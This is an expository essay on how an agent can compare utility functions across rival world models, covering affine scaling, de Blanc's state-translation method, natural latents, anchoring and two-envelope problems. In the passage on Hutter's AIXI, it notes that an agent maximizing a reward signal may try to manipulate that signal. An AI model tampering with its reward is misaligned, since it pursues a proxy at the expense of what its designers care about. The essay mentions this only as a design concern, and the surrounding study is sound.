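# Comparing utilities across rival world models

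## Why utilities from different world models have no common unit

A world model, or ontology, is the set of possible states and laws an agent uses to represent the world. In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to those states, or to outcomes, and the agent tries to maximize its expected utility. An agent may be unsure which of several world models is right, and each model may come with a utility function over its own states. To choose, the agent has to weigh these functions against each other, but the functions themselves don't determine how many units of one equal a unit of another.

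De Blanc (2011) gives a simple example of values tied to a model in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent that models the world with classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. Its designers then replace the classical model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the old utility function has nothing left to apply to. De Blanc proposes translating the old function into the new model. A different problem arises when the agent has a separate utility function for each model and some confidence in both.

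People may be in a similar position. In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Wei Dai writes that the only utility function humans seem to have is defined over an ontology very unlike the fundamental one, and that even this function has gaps, because a person can only answer "I don't know" about some states. So assuming a complete utility function for every model is an idealization, but utilities from different models would still lack a common unit without it.

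Economists face the same problem when they compare one person's utility with another's, and moral philosophers face it when they ask how to act under uncertainty between moral theories. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call these two problems formally analogous. In the moral case, utility is replaced by choice-worthiness, the strength of the reasons for an option according to one theory. Suppose a policy would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Adopting it would be wrong according to average utilitarianism, and rejecting it would be wrong according to total utilitarianism, but there is no obvious way to tell which would be more wrong.

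Most of the theory of common scales grew out of that moral question, where two moral theories can disagree about the same options under the same facts. Its results need some care when applied to world models, which disagree about the facts and often about what there is to value.

### What a utility function fixes

A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a model, a theory or any other claim. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a medical case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, can treat a skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which, so her credence in each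 possibility is 0.5. Suppose relief has a utility of 90, a cure 100 and death −100. Drugs B and C then each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has 90. Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other two would do better.

She could not have worked this out from the order of the outcomes alone. If the bad result of B and C had a utility of 85, it would still be the worst of the three outcomes, but each of those drugs would have an expected utility of 92.5 and she should choose one of them. Expected utility depends on the distances between outcomes, so those distances must be meaningful.

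Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to give utilities a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the procedure with three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She compares a sure trip to Bangkok with a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until she likes both options equally. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. Bangkok's utility is then 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5.

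Both sets of numbers describe the same traveller equally well, and multiplying by 4 and adding 1 converts one set to the other. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four conditions, then some utility function represents the agent as maximizing expected utility, and the other functions that do so are exactly its positive affine transformations. The conditions are that the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never form a cycle, small enough changes of probability do not reverse them, and they ignore whatever two lotteries have in common.

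These transformations preserve the ratio of one interval to another. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the example of an agent that assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. Those numbers mean only that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60 per cent of the step from no ice cream to vanilla. Doubling all three, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change how the agent behaves.

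More information about preferences would not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank every option identically, including lotteries. The options might range from a living hell to a dream come true for one of them, and only from quite bad to bad for the other. Their preferences don't determine whether they differ in this way, and the same is true of two world models whose utility functions imply identical preferences over all options.

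### One utility function, or one for each model

Under most uncertainty about the world, utilities still share a unit. In the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, the agent is unsure which state of the world is actual, and each act leads to some outcome in each state. Savage requires an outcome to be equally desirable in every state in which it occurs. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a walk might assign a utility of 10 to a dry walk without it, 8 to a walk with it, and 0 to getting wet. If the chance of rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 7 and taking it has 8. Multiplying every utility by a thousand changes the totals to 7,000 and 8,000, but taking the umbrella is still better. The unit is arbitrary, but the choice doesn't depend on it because the same unit applies whether or not it rains.

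An agent can be unsure between whole world models and still be in this comfortable position, provided one utility function applies in all of them. The position changes once each model has its own. Write U₁ and U₂ for the two functions, p₁ and p₂ for the credences in the two models, and π for whatever the agent is choosing. The obvious thing to maximize is

p₁U₁(π) + p₂U₂(π).

Replacing U₂ with aU₂ + b, where a is positive, doesn't change the preferences it represents. The constant b adds the same amount, p₂b, to the total for every option, so it cannot affect the choice. The multiplier a can, because it makes the second term larger or smaller relative to the first. Stuart Armstrong makes the same point about a single agent unsure of its own values in *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*. He distinguishes a utility function from a utility class, which contains all the functions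 that represent the same preferences. A weighted sum requires one particular function from each class, and the preferences don't determine which one.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant argued, with an example, that uncertainty about values can be turned into uncertainty about facts only after a unit is chosen. He was replying to a post on the forum LessWrong. *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?* (Chris_Leong, 2019) had proposed something like this conversion, in which an agent that discovered apples to be twice as valuable could pretend that it had received twice as many apples.

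Suppose an agent has equal credence in two hypotheses. On the first, a human life and a chicken's life have the same value, and on the second, the human life is worth a million times as much. If we fix the human's value at 1 on both hypotheses, the chicken is worth either 1 or one millionth, which averages to about 0.5, so the human is worth about twice as much as the chicken. If we instead fix the chicken's value at 1, the human is worth either 1 or 1,000,000, which averages to about 500,000 times the chicken's value.

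The two averages lead to opposite decisions when the agent must choose between saving one human and saving 1,000 chickens. With the human as the unit, the human counts for 1 and the chickens for about 500, so the agent saves the chickens. With the chicken as the unit, the human counts for about 500,000 and the chickens for 1,000, so the agent saves the human. Changing the unit does not change the agent's preferences under either hypothesis. In both calculations, the agent should save the chickens under the hypothesis of equal value and the human under the other.

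In the weighted sum, a always multiplies the credence p₂, so making a function's unit ten times as large has the same effect on choices as making the odds on its model ten times as high. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives an example. April thinks research on AI alignment has a 10 per cent chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn puts the chance at 0.001 per cent and the value at 100 trillion lives. Both get an expected value of 1 billion lives and fund the same things, so the paper concludes that their behaviour alone cannot show who holds which view. A credence of 0.4 in a rival world model therefore means little for a decision until someone fixes the units.

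### Policies as the shared domain

If two models have different states, there may be no state to which both utility functions assign a number. In de Blanc's formal treatment, a model has a finite set of hidden states. At each step it takes in the agent's action, moves to a new state with some probability, and outputs a reading to the agent's sensors. Models with different states still share the same possible actions and sensor readings, because these belong to the agent's body.

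A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. An agent can state this rule entirely in terms of what it has sensed and done, so the same policy applies under every model. Given a policy, a model assigns probabilities to its own states and the model's utility function assigns them values, which together give an expected utility.

In one of de Blanc's examples, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, but the corridor may have five. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In a variation on this example, a programmer writes a separate utility function for each corridor, each giving 1 for every move that finishes at the right end, and the agent starts at the left end with ten moves. The policy "always move right" reaches the right end on the third move in the short corridor and on the fourth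 in the long one, so it scores 8 under the first model and 7 under the second. "Always move left" scores 0 under both. The programmer can define both utility functions without matching positions in the short corridor to positions in the long one.

Each utility function then becomes a list with one number for every policy, in the same order. Armstrong also treats two utility functions as interchangeable if they have the same values on every strategy open to the agent. A commenter under his post objected that it is more natural to assign utilities to outcomes. That may well be so when everyone accepts the same outcomes, but there is no agreed list of outcomes between a classical model and a quantum one, which leaves only policies.

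However, the shared list does not provide a common unit. The 8 and the 7 in the corridor are still on separate scales, and the programmer could rescale either one at will. The list does give the two functions the same domain, so it makes sense to ask for the highest value, lowest value and spread of each.

### Ten policies and two models

For example, an agent can follow any one of ten policies but is unsure which of two world models is correct. The stakes in each model are the difference in utility between the available policies according to that model. They are small in the compact model and vastly larger in the expansive one.

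| Policy | Compact model (credence 0.6) | Expansive model (credence 0.4) | Credence-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (each) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 6 to 9 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 400 |

If the numbers represent lives saved, any of policies 1 to 5 saves an expected 0.6 lives, and policy 10 saves an expected 400. Policy 10's expected value is more than 600 times higher, even though the agent thinks it more likely than not that policy 10 will save nobody. Policy 10 would keep the higher expected value until the agent's credence in the expansive model fell below 1 in 1,001.

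Measuring utility in "lives saved" makes a life in the compact model count for as much as a life in the expansive one, which amounts to choosing a common scale. Without that unit, the column for the compact model could as well read 700 where it now reads 1. The agent's preferences given the compact model would be the same, but policies 1 to 5 would win by 420 to 400. They win with any multiplier above about 667. One could argue for keeping the original 400, on the ground that a model with little at stake should count for little. Later sections apply other rules to the same table.

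The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two proposals for deciding under moral uncertainty without a common scale, and both carry over to world models. Under one, "My Favorite Theory", a person follows whichever theory she finds most probable. In the table, an agent using this rule would follow the compact model and choose any of policies 1 to 5. But suppose the agent notices that the compact model has two versions, which differ only in a detail irrelevant to these ten policies, and gives each a credence of 0.3. The expansive model, at 0.4, is now the most probable, so the agent switches to policy 10. Johan Gustafsson once defended the rule for moral theories but has since given it up, because following it can lead to a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative according to every theory the agent takes seriously.

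Under "My Favorite Option", the agent picks the option most likely to be right. Splitting the compact model does not affect this rule, because policies 1 to 5 are right with probability 0.6 either way. But the rule would give the same answer whether policy 10 saved two lives or two billion in the expansive model, and it can also produce cyclic preferences. Anyone who thinks the size of a possible loss should matter as well as its probability has to go back to adding utilities, which requires a common scale.

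### What a common scale is for

A normalization is a rule that sets the common scale by making some feature equal across all the utility functions. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three things someone could mean by adopting one. They discuss moral theories, but the distinction does not depend on that.

The most ambitious aim is to state how the values truly compare. Between persons, this would mean claiming that everyone's best possible lives are equally good and their worst equally bad. In the ten-policy example, someone who multiplied the compact column by 700 with this aim would be claiming that one unit in the compact model matters 700 times as much as one unit in the expansive model. That is very hard to believe if both units stand for lives.

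A person can also normalize utilities while accepting that the normalized comparison is not the true one. The parallel among people is the "utility monster", whose preferences are so much stronger than everyone else's that a plain sum of utilities would always favor him. One can accept that his preferences are that strong and still think it fair to scale them down before adding. For the ten policies, this would mean agreeing that a life has the same value in both models but denying that the agent should act on the unadjusted sum. The obvious objection is that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and this applies at least as well to world models.

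The remaining possibility is that no true comparison exists, and the agent adopts a common scale by convention because it has to decide somehow. Range voting uses such a convention for people. Voters score every candidate on one fixed scale, and counting the votes doesn't require assuming that a score of ten expresses the same strength of feeling in every voter.

Which of these is available depends partly on whether any true comparisons exist, and philosophers disagree about whether they do for moral theories. John Broome holds that most theories of value have their own units, which may be incomparable. Others, including MacAskill and Ord in a book with Krister Bykvist, suggest that every moral theory places its options on the same scale of choice-worthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a doubt about this shared scale, and the doubt is no easier to answer for world models.

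Suppose two world models have the same laws and make the same predictions, and their utility functions differ only by a factor of a thousand. No observation could favour either model, and it is unclear whether they are really rivals. The same problem arises for two moral theories that rank all actions and outcomes identically, if one assigns every difference a thousand times the size. It is unclear what could count as evidence for one theory over the other.

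Which of the three aims is correct seems to depend mostly on how much the models have in common. If both contain lives of the same kind, a true comparison seems possible, and anyone who departs from it needs a reason for weighting decisions differently. If only one model contains atoms, a convention may be the best an agent can do. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take no stand on which aim is correct, since their purpose is to compare normalization methods, not to defend normalizing.

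## Translating the old utility function into the new model

An agent that starts with only one utility function may never need to compare two. If it comes to doubt its world model, it can translate the old function into the rival model, and the translated utilities keep their original unit. De Blanc worked out a method for an agent that replaces one model with another, but he expected a practical version to handle uncertainty too. In that version, before the agent was switched on, the programmer would write a utility function for one model that people can understand, and a procedure would translate it into every other model the agent might hold.

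He also considers a simpler option, defining utility over the agent's sensor readings, which all the models share. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way, always maximizing the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, for which a reward signal is only a proxy, and because the agent may try to manipulate the signal. He therefore defines utility over states of the world, which means translating it when a new model has different states.

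### Matching the states of two models

In a finite state model, one table for each action x gives the probability of moving from any hidden state to any other. Another table gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. These tables are T₀ˣ and A₀ in the old model, and T₁ˣ and A₁ in the new one.

The translation uses a map φ from new states to old ones. A new state may have no single counterpart, so φ gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. A second map, φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones but need not be an exact inverse of φ, despite its name. De Blanc requires the maps to depend on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have nearly identical structures, the maps should match them up nearly perfectly. He expects this to be useful because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

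One can test a pair of maps by comparing two predictions of how an action changes a state in the new model. The new model makes the first prediction directly. For the second, φ translates the state into the old model, the old model predicts the effect of the action, and φ⁻¹ translates the result back. If the maps are good, the two predictions agree. The same should hold for a state in the old model when the second prediction goes through the new model. A state and its translation should also produce similar sensor readings.

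De Blanc measures disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P gives the outcomes probabilities pᵢ and Q gives them qᵢ, the divergence of Q from P is

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. It grows when Q gives a low probability to something that P makes likely, and it is infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. For example, if P describes a fair coin and Q gives heads a probability of 3/4, the divergence is about 0.21 bits.

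Each model's own prediction plays the part of P, and the prediction by way of the other model plays the part of Q. The method adds up the divergences over all starting states and actions, and chooses both maps together to minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹).

(The printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which gives tables of the wrong size. The version above follows de Blanc's description in words.)

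### When the corridor has five locations

In de Blanc's own version of the corridor example, the agent has one utility function, written for a corridor with four locations. It assigns a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to everywhere else. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The most plausible action is still to stand at the right end. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected.

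He searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that reduce the sum until no small change reduces it further. Such a search can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, and his program found several of these. The best result from ten runs matched the locations as follows.

| New location | Old location under φ | Translated utility |
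|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The middle location has no counterpart in the old corridor, so φ splits its probability almost evenly between the two old inner locations. The translated utility of a new state is the expected value of the old utility function under the distribution over old states that φ assigns to it. Both inner locations had a utility of 0, so the middle location gets 0, and the agent correctly heads for the right end.

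The match is not exact. Suppose the agent is at the left end and moves right. The new model predicts location 2 with certainty, but going through the old model gives location 2 a probability of only 0.715, which adds about 0.48 bits to the sum. De Blanc observes that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is reasonably accurate for an old inner location, which maps back to itself with a probability of about 0.85, but the new middle location does so with a probability of only 0.276.

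He calls the method ad hoc. It works only for one class of models, and the computation becomes intractable for large ones. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and an agent whose sensors or motors change.

### The stakes in every new model have a ceiling

De Blanc doesn't discuss what his method implies for comparing utilities across models, but some consequences follow from how he defines the translated function. Write U₀ for the old function, U₁ for the translated one, and φ(r|s) for the probability that new state s corresponds to old state r. Then

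U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r|s) U₀(r).

For each new state, the probabilities add up to 1, so U₁(s) is a weighted average of old utilities. If the programmer replaces U₀ with aU₀ + b, the translated function becomes aU₁ + b. Both functions change together, so the choice between policies no longer depends on the unit. Translation puts the earlier scores of 8 and 7 for "always move right" on the same scale, so an agent with equal credence in the two corridors can give the policy an expected utility of 7.5.

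Each new state's utility is an average of old states' utilities, so no new state can be better than the best old state or worse than the worst, however large the new world is. When utility depends on a single state, this limits the stakes of every new model. If utility adds up over time, the limit applies at each step, so a new model in which the agent acts for longer could still have a larger total. The limit does not depend on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because any map from new states to distributions over old ones gives an average.

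In the ten-policy example, suppose the agent began with the compact model, where every state has a utility between 0 and 1. Policy 10's utility of 1,000 in the expansive model then becomes at most 1 after translation. With a credence of 0.6 in the compact model and 0.4 in the expansive one, policy 10 has an expected utility of at most 0.4, while policies 1 to 5 have at least 0.6. The expansive model can no longer determine the choice when the agent gives it low credence. Deliberately choosing a bounded utility function would have the same effect, but here the bound just happens to follow from the best and worst states of the first model.

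Translation can also narrow the range of utilities. Suppose the agent had started with the long, five-location corridor and assigned a utility of 1 to standing in the middle and 0 to standing anywhere else. Translating from the long corridor to the short one would give the short corridor's two inner locations utilities of 0.270 and 0.283, so its best state would be worth less than a third of the long corridor's best state. Because averaging can narrow the range but never widen it, the method tends to favour the model the agent started with. It seems hard to justify giving a model more influence simply because the agent learned it first.

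### Matching states or re-applying a formula

Wei Dai describes a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Suppose its old model allows for at most 10 coins in the house, and its utility is the number of coins it has collected. The robot now has some credence in a new model that allows for up to 1,000.

State matching cannot give any new state a utility above 10. Below that limit, utilities depend on how the states are matched. If they are matched in proportion, 700 coins correspond to 7 old ones, so each new coin is worth a hundredth of an old one. If they are matched by number of coins, every state with 10 or more coins is worth 10. The robot could instead ignore the matching and reapply the formula "one unit per coin", which makes 1,000 coins worth 1,000.

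These translations can lead to opposite choices. Suppose the robot has equal credence in the two models. Policy A collects 10 coins if the old model is right and none if the new one is, so its expected utility is 5. Policy B collects 200 coins if the new model is right and none if the old one is. Its expected utility is 1 if the robot matches states in proportion, 5 if it matches them by number, and 100 if it counts coins.

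The old utility function cannot determine which of these is correct. Its programmer might have meant the number of coins, the number of coins up to a maximum of 10, or ten times the fraction of the possible coins collected. All three give the same utility in every state of the old model and differ only in the new one. Likewise, the two answers in the corridor, "stand at the right end" and "stand three steps from the left end", pick out the same location until the corridor gets longer.

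The scale therefore depends on someone's judgement about what mattered in the old model. Counting the coins seems right if the owner wants to spend them, but the fraction collected may be closer to what matters if the owner wants a tidy floor. For the ten policies, counting seems much more plausible, because it is hard to see why saving a life would matter less in a world that turned out to contain more lives. But counting restores the 1,000 in the expansive model and removes the ceiling. It also anchors the comparison by assuming that a coin or a life has the same value in both models.

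### Translating the meaning of a variable

A utility function that counts coins is useless if the new model doesn't represent coins. In Dai's story, a prankster upgrades the robot's world model to particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input, so it crashes when it receives something else. To use the function again, the robot would first have to work out which particles make up coins.

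More recent work looks for conditions under which that is possible. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that people's values depend on latent variables in their world models, such as friends and trees, and not on the low-level state of the universe. A latent variable is something an agent does not observe directly but includes in its model to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent, Alice, can be sure that the latent variables of another agent, Bob, determine hers. They assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, and that each agent's latent variables fully explain the connection between those parts.

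Alice's variable must be a natural latent, which means it must satisfy mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the two parts are independent of each other once the variable's value is known. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to determine that value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give almost no information about a distant portion.

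If Alice's variable meets both conditions, its value can be determined from either part of the world, so both parts contain that information. Bob's variables explain everything the parts have in common, so they must contain it too. The conditions are also necessary to guarantee this. Bob could use the whole of the first part as his latent variable, or the whole of the second. Alice's variable must be recoverable from his in both cases, so it must be recoverable from either part alone. When both agents use natural latents for the same two parts, each variable determines the other.

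Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would let de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent find temperature in its new quantum model if the old and new models agree about separate portions of the gas and the new model fully explains how those portions are connected. The agent's goal would then have a meaning in the new model, but the theorem would not supply a unit of utility. Its conditions are stated in terms of probabilistic independence and entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Neither changes when the values of a variable are relabeled, so temperature in Celsius, temperature in Fahrenheit and the cube of either one qualify equally well. The theorem can match a value in one model with a value in the other, but it cannot show that one difference between values matters twice as much as another.

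Alice can still use the match to transfer her old utilities, but then the scale comes from her decision to keep them. If Bob's model has its own utility function, the match provides no way to compare that function with hers. The guarantee also covers only observations on which the models agree. The robot's two models disagree about whether it could ever find 700 coins, so it cannot use the theorem to work out how much 700 coins are worth. Large differences in stakes will often come from this kind of disagreement.

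### Human values as the starting point

Learning that apples consist of atoms does not stop anyone from wanting to eat them. Dai's explanation is that people have not translated their values into the new model at all. Everyday human models treat oneself, other people and inanimate matter as basic, and treat pain almost as a label attached to a person. People keep those models and use physics only where it improves a particular prediction. Dai doubts that this will still work in a future where someone may have countless copies running on different hardware, or where minds merge into groups with no clear boundaries. There may be no principled translation to find, since evolution built the original models piecemeal.

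The gaps Dai finds in human values cause trouble for both kinds of translation. One gap appears when the number of people becomes extremely large. State matching cannot fill it, because an average that includes an undefined utility is itself undefined. Counting produces a number, but only by extending a formula to cases where the person had no settled preference. An expansive model may well describe a world that large, so its stakes would depend on values the person never had.

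## Fixing the scale by something both models value

An agent that reapplies the formula "one unit per coin" uses the coin as an anchor, an outcome or resource that it treats as equally valuable in every model. An agent whose models have separate utility functions can also choose an anchor and measure the value of everything else against it.

Some philosophers think that an anchor can be correct and not just convenient. If two moral theories both value pleasure, they may really agree about how much a given pleasure matters, and someone unsure between them could use that agreement to set a common scale. These arguments are about moral theories, and they apply to world models only if both models contain the thing used as the anchor.

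### One agreed difference fixes the scale

Suppose an agent decides that the step from outcome y to outcome x is equally large in two models. The multiplier a on the second utility function then has to satisfy

U₁(x) − U₁(y) = a[U₂(x) − U₂(y)].

As long as x is better than y in both models, only one value of a makes the step from y to x the same size in both. If the step is 2 units in the first model and 6 in the second, a is 1/3, and every other difference in the second model also shrinks to a third of its size. Equating this one step therefore fixes how every difference in one model compares with every difference in the other.

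A second agreed difference gives a second equation for a, and the two equations often have different solutions. In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik discusses an example that AlexMennen published in 2013. Someone prefers B to A and C to B, but is unsure by how much. She has equal credence in two hypotheses, that the step from A to C is twice the step from A to B and that it is ten times that step. She must choose between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of C and an 80 per cent chance of A.

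| Step with a value of 1 on both hypotheses | Expected utility of B | Expected utility of the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1.2 |
| A to C | 0.3 | 0.2 |

She should take the lottery if she anchors on the step from A to B, but she should take B if she anchors on the step from A to C. Switching to the second anchor divides the "ten times" hypothesis's utility function by 10 and the other by 2, so the relative influence of the "ten times" hypothesis falls to a fifth of what it was. Neither anchor seems better justified than the other, and she cannot use both, because the ratio between the two steps differs between the hypotheses.

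### When two theories value the same thing

An agent therefore needs a reason to prefer one anchor. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, describes a case where the reason seems clear. Clara is certain that only consequences matter morally and that pleasure is good in itself, but she is unsure whether beauty is too. According to one theory, T₁, pleasure is the only good. According to the other, T₂, beauty is also good, and a certain amount of it is worth one unit of pleasure. Tarsney names the unit of pleasure a hedon and the matching amount of beauty an aestheton. If Clara's credence in T₁ is p, the expected value of an option O is

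EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O).

With p = 0.7, for example, an option that yields 6 hedons and 15 aesthetons has an expected value of 6 + 0.3 × 15 = 10.5, slightly more than an option that yields 10 hedons and no beauty. Clara doesn't need to compare T₁ as a whole with T₂ as a whole, because she has no doubts about the value of pleasure and T₂ already includes a rate of exchange between pleasure and beauty.

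The anchor doesn't have to appear in every theory. Suppose Clara gives some credence to a theory on which only pleasure is good, and some to a theory on which only knowledge is. These share nothing, but a third theory on which both are good can link them. Tarsney requires that all the linking theories use the same rate of exchange. Similarly, if two world models have nothing in common, an agent might link them through a third that contains the valuable things from both. But it would be odd if a model with a credence of one in a million fixed the scale for two models that the agent took much more seriously.

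Tarsney also points out that two theories can both value pleasure without valuing it equally. Clara might think that if moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, pleasure is the only good, and that otherwise morality consists in pursuing whatever people value, including pleasure, knowledge and friendship. She would then have no obvious reason to think that a unit of pleasure matters equally in both cases. This doubt seems likely to arise often with world models. One model might treat pain as a basic feature of a person and another as a pattern among particles, and using the word "pain" for both does not show that they matter equally.

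Jacob Ross suggested working in the opposite direction, starting from judgements about what an uncertain person should do. In the ten-policy example, someone convinced that the agent should choose one of policies 1 to 5 is committed to a multiplier above about 667 for the compact model, and someone convinced that it should choose policy 10 is committed to a smaller one. Tarsney objects that we then learn how many units in one theory equal one in another, but not why. The judgement could also be misread, since a person may favour policies 1 to 5 because she dislikes long shots rather than because she thinks the compact model's lives matter more.

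*Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Riedener 2019) offers a possible answer to the demand for an explanation. Riedener argues that comparisons between moral theories result from an ideal deliberation, governed by certain epistemic norms, about what a person ought to do in light of her uncertainty. No comparison holds independently of the people who are uncertain about the theories. If this is right, Ross's procedure does not need a hidden fact to explain its results. But two agents who start from different judgements might then reach different scales, and it isn't obvious that either would be mistaken.

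### Average and total utilitarianism

Andrew Sepielli once suggested a more formal test for shared value. On his proposal, if two theories agree on the ratios of the differences in value among a set of options, then each difference is the same size in both theories. William MacAskill replied that two theories may agree in this way about several sets of options, each giving a different scale, so Sepielli dropped the idea.

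Average and total utilitarianism agree about ratios among worlds with the same population, whatever its size. In a world of N people, one extra unit of wellbeing for one person adds 1 to the total and 1/N to the average, so giving that improvement the same value on both views means multiplying the average view's utilities by N. Nothing in the two views determines which N to use, although N = 1 seems natural because the average and total are then the same number.

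Suppose the policy that halves average wellbeing and quadruples the population applies to 8 billion people with an average wellbeing of 10. Total wellbeing rises from 80 billion to 160 billion, and the average falls from 10 to 5.

| Population at which the two views agree | Gain on the total view | Loss on the average view | Credence in the average view needed to reject the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
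| 1 | 80 billion | 5 | all but about 1 in 16 billion |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 40 billion | more than 2/3 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 80 billion | 5 × 10¹⁰⁰ | more than about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹⁰ |

If the scale is set so that the two views agree about one-person worlds, the total view determines almost every real decision in which they conflict, even for someone who is nearly certain that it is false. If they are set to agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view does instead. Anchoring at the present population gives a much more moderate answer, and it has some appeal because it makes helping somebody alive today equally valuable on both views. However, the present population has no special role in either view, and people who adopted this anchor a century apart would have different scales.

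Tarsney's stricter test might rule out all three anchors. It requires the two views to agree on why something matters as well as on ratios, and they arguably disagree about why. On the total view, a person's wellbeing matters by itself, while on the average view it matters through its effect on the average. This would be a principled reason to refuse the comparison, but it would leave someone unsure between the two views with no scale for comparing them.

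### The two-envelopes problem

Choosing an anchor can also lead to an error that looks like ordinary arithmetic. In the two-envelopes problem, one envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and a player picks one at random. If hers holds x, the other seems equally likely to hold x/2 or 2x, which averages to 1.25x, so she should swap. But once she has swapped, the same argument favors swapping back.

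Garrabrant's example of the human and the chicken has the same form. In it, one human is worth R chickens, where R is either 1 or 1,000,000. Fixing the chicken's value gave E[R] ≈ 500,000, and fixing the human's value gave 1/E[1/R] ≈ 2. These differ because E[R] × E[1/R] is greater than 1 for any positive R that could take more than one value. Large values of R dominate E[R], so fixing the chicken's value gives nearly all the influence to the hypothesis that humans matter far more. Small values dominate E[1/R], so fixing the human's value gives nearly all of it to the hypothesis that they matter equally.

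A commenter in *Is the two-envelope problem, as you understand it, a problem for anything*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that an agent that maximizes median value avoids the two-envelope problem, because the reciprocal of the median is the median of the reciprocal. But a median ignores how extreme the outlying values are, and the reason for adding utilities was to take the size of a loss into account. The commenter thinks the problem remains for anyone who counts a higher expected value in favour of an act, including people who also accept moral constraints or ignore very small probabilities.

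Tomasik attributes the difficulty to having more than one utility function. In his main example, two elephants and a human are about to suffer temporary pain, and we can spare either the human or both elephants. He assumes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, an old estimate that he keeps only for convenience. He gives equal credence to two hypotheses. If every animal counts equally, helping the elephants is twice as good as helping the human. If animals count in proportion to their neurons, it is half as good. When the value of helping the human is set to 1 under both hypotheses, the expected value of helping the elephants is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 1.25. When the value of helping the elephants is set to 1 instead, the expected value of helping the human is also 1.25.

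Suppose we care about only one physical quantity, such as the firing rate of certain neurons, and must choose between creating a happy human and two happy elephants for a minute. We have measured the human at 1 and think the elephants are equally likely to be at 1/2 or 2. The elephants then have an expected utility of 1.25 and the human has 1, so no paradox arises. Switching from the elephants to the human gains 1/2 if the elephants are at 1/2, but loses 1 if they are at 2. The relative calculation leaves out this difference because it treats a halving and a doubling as if they always started from the same amount.

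This solution isn't available with two utility functions. On one function, f₁, the two elephants are worth half a human, and on the other, f₂, they are worth two. If both functions value the human at 1, their average favours the elephants by 1.25 to 1. If we multiply f₁ by 1,000, the average favours the human instead, by 500.5 to 251. Nothing we could learn about elephants would show which multiplier is right.

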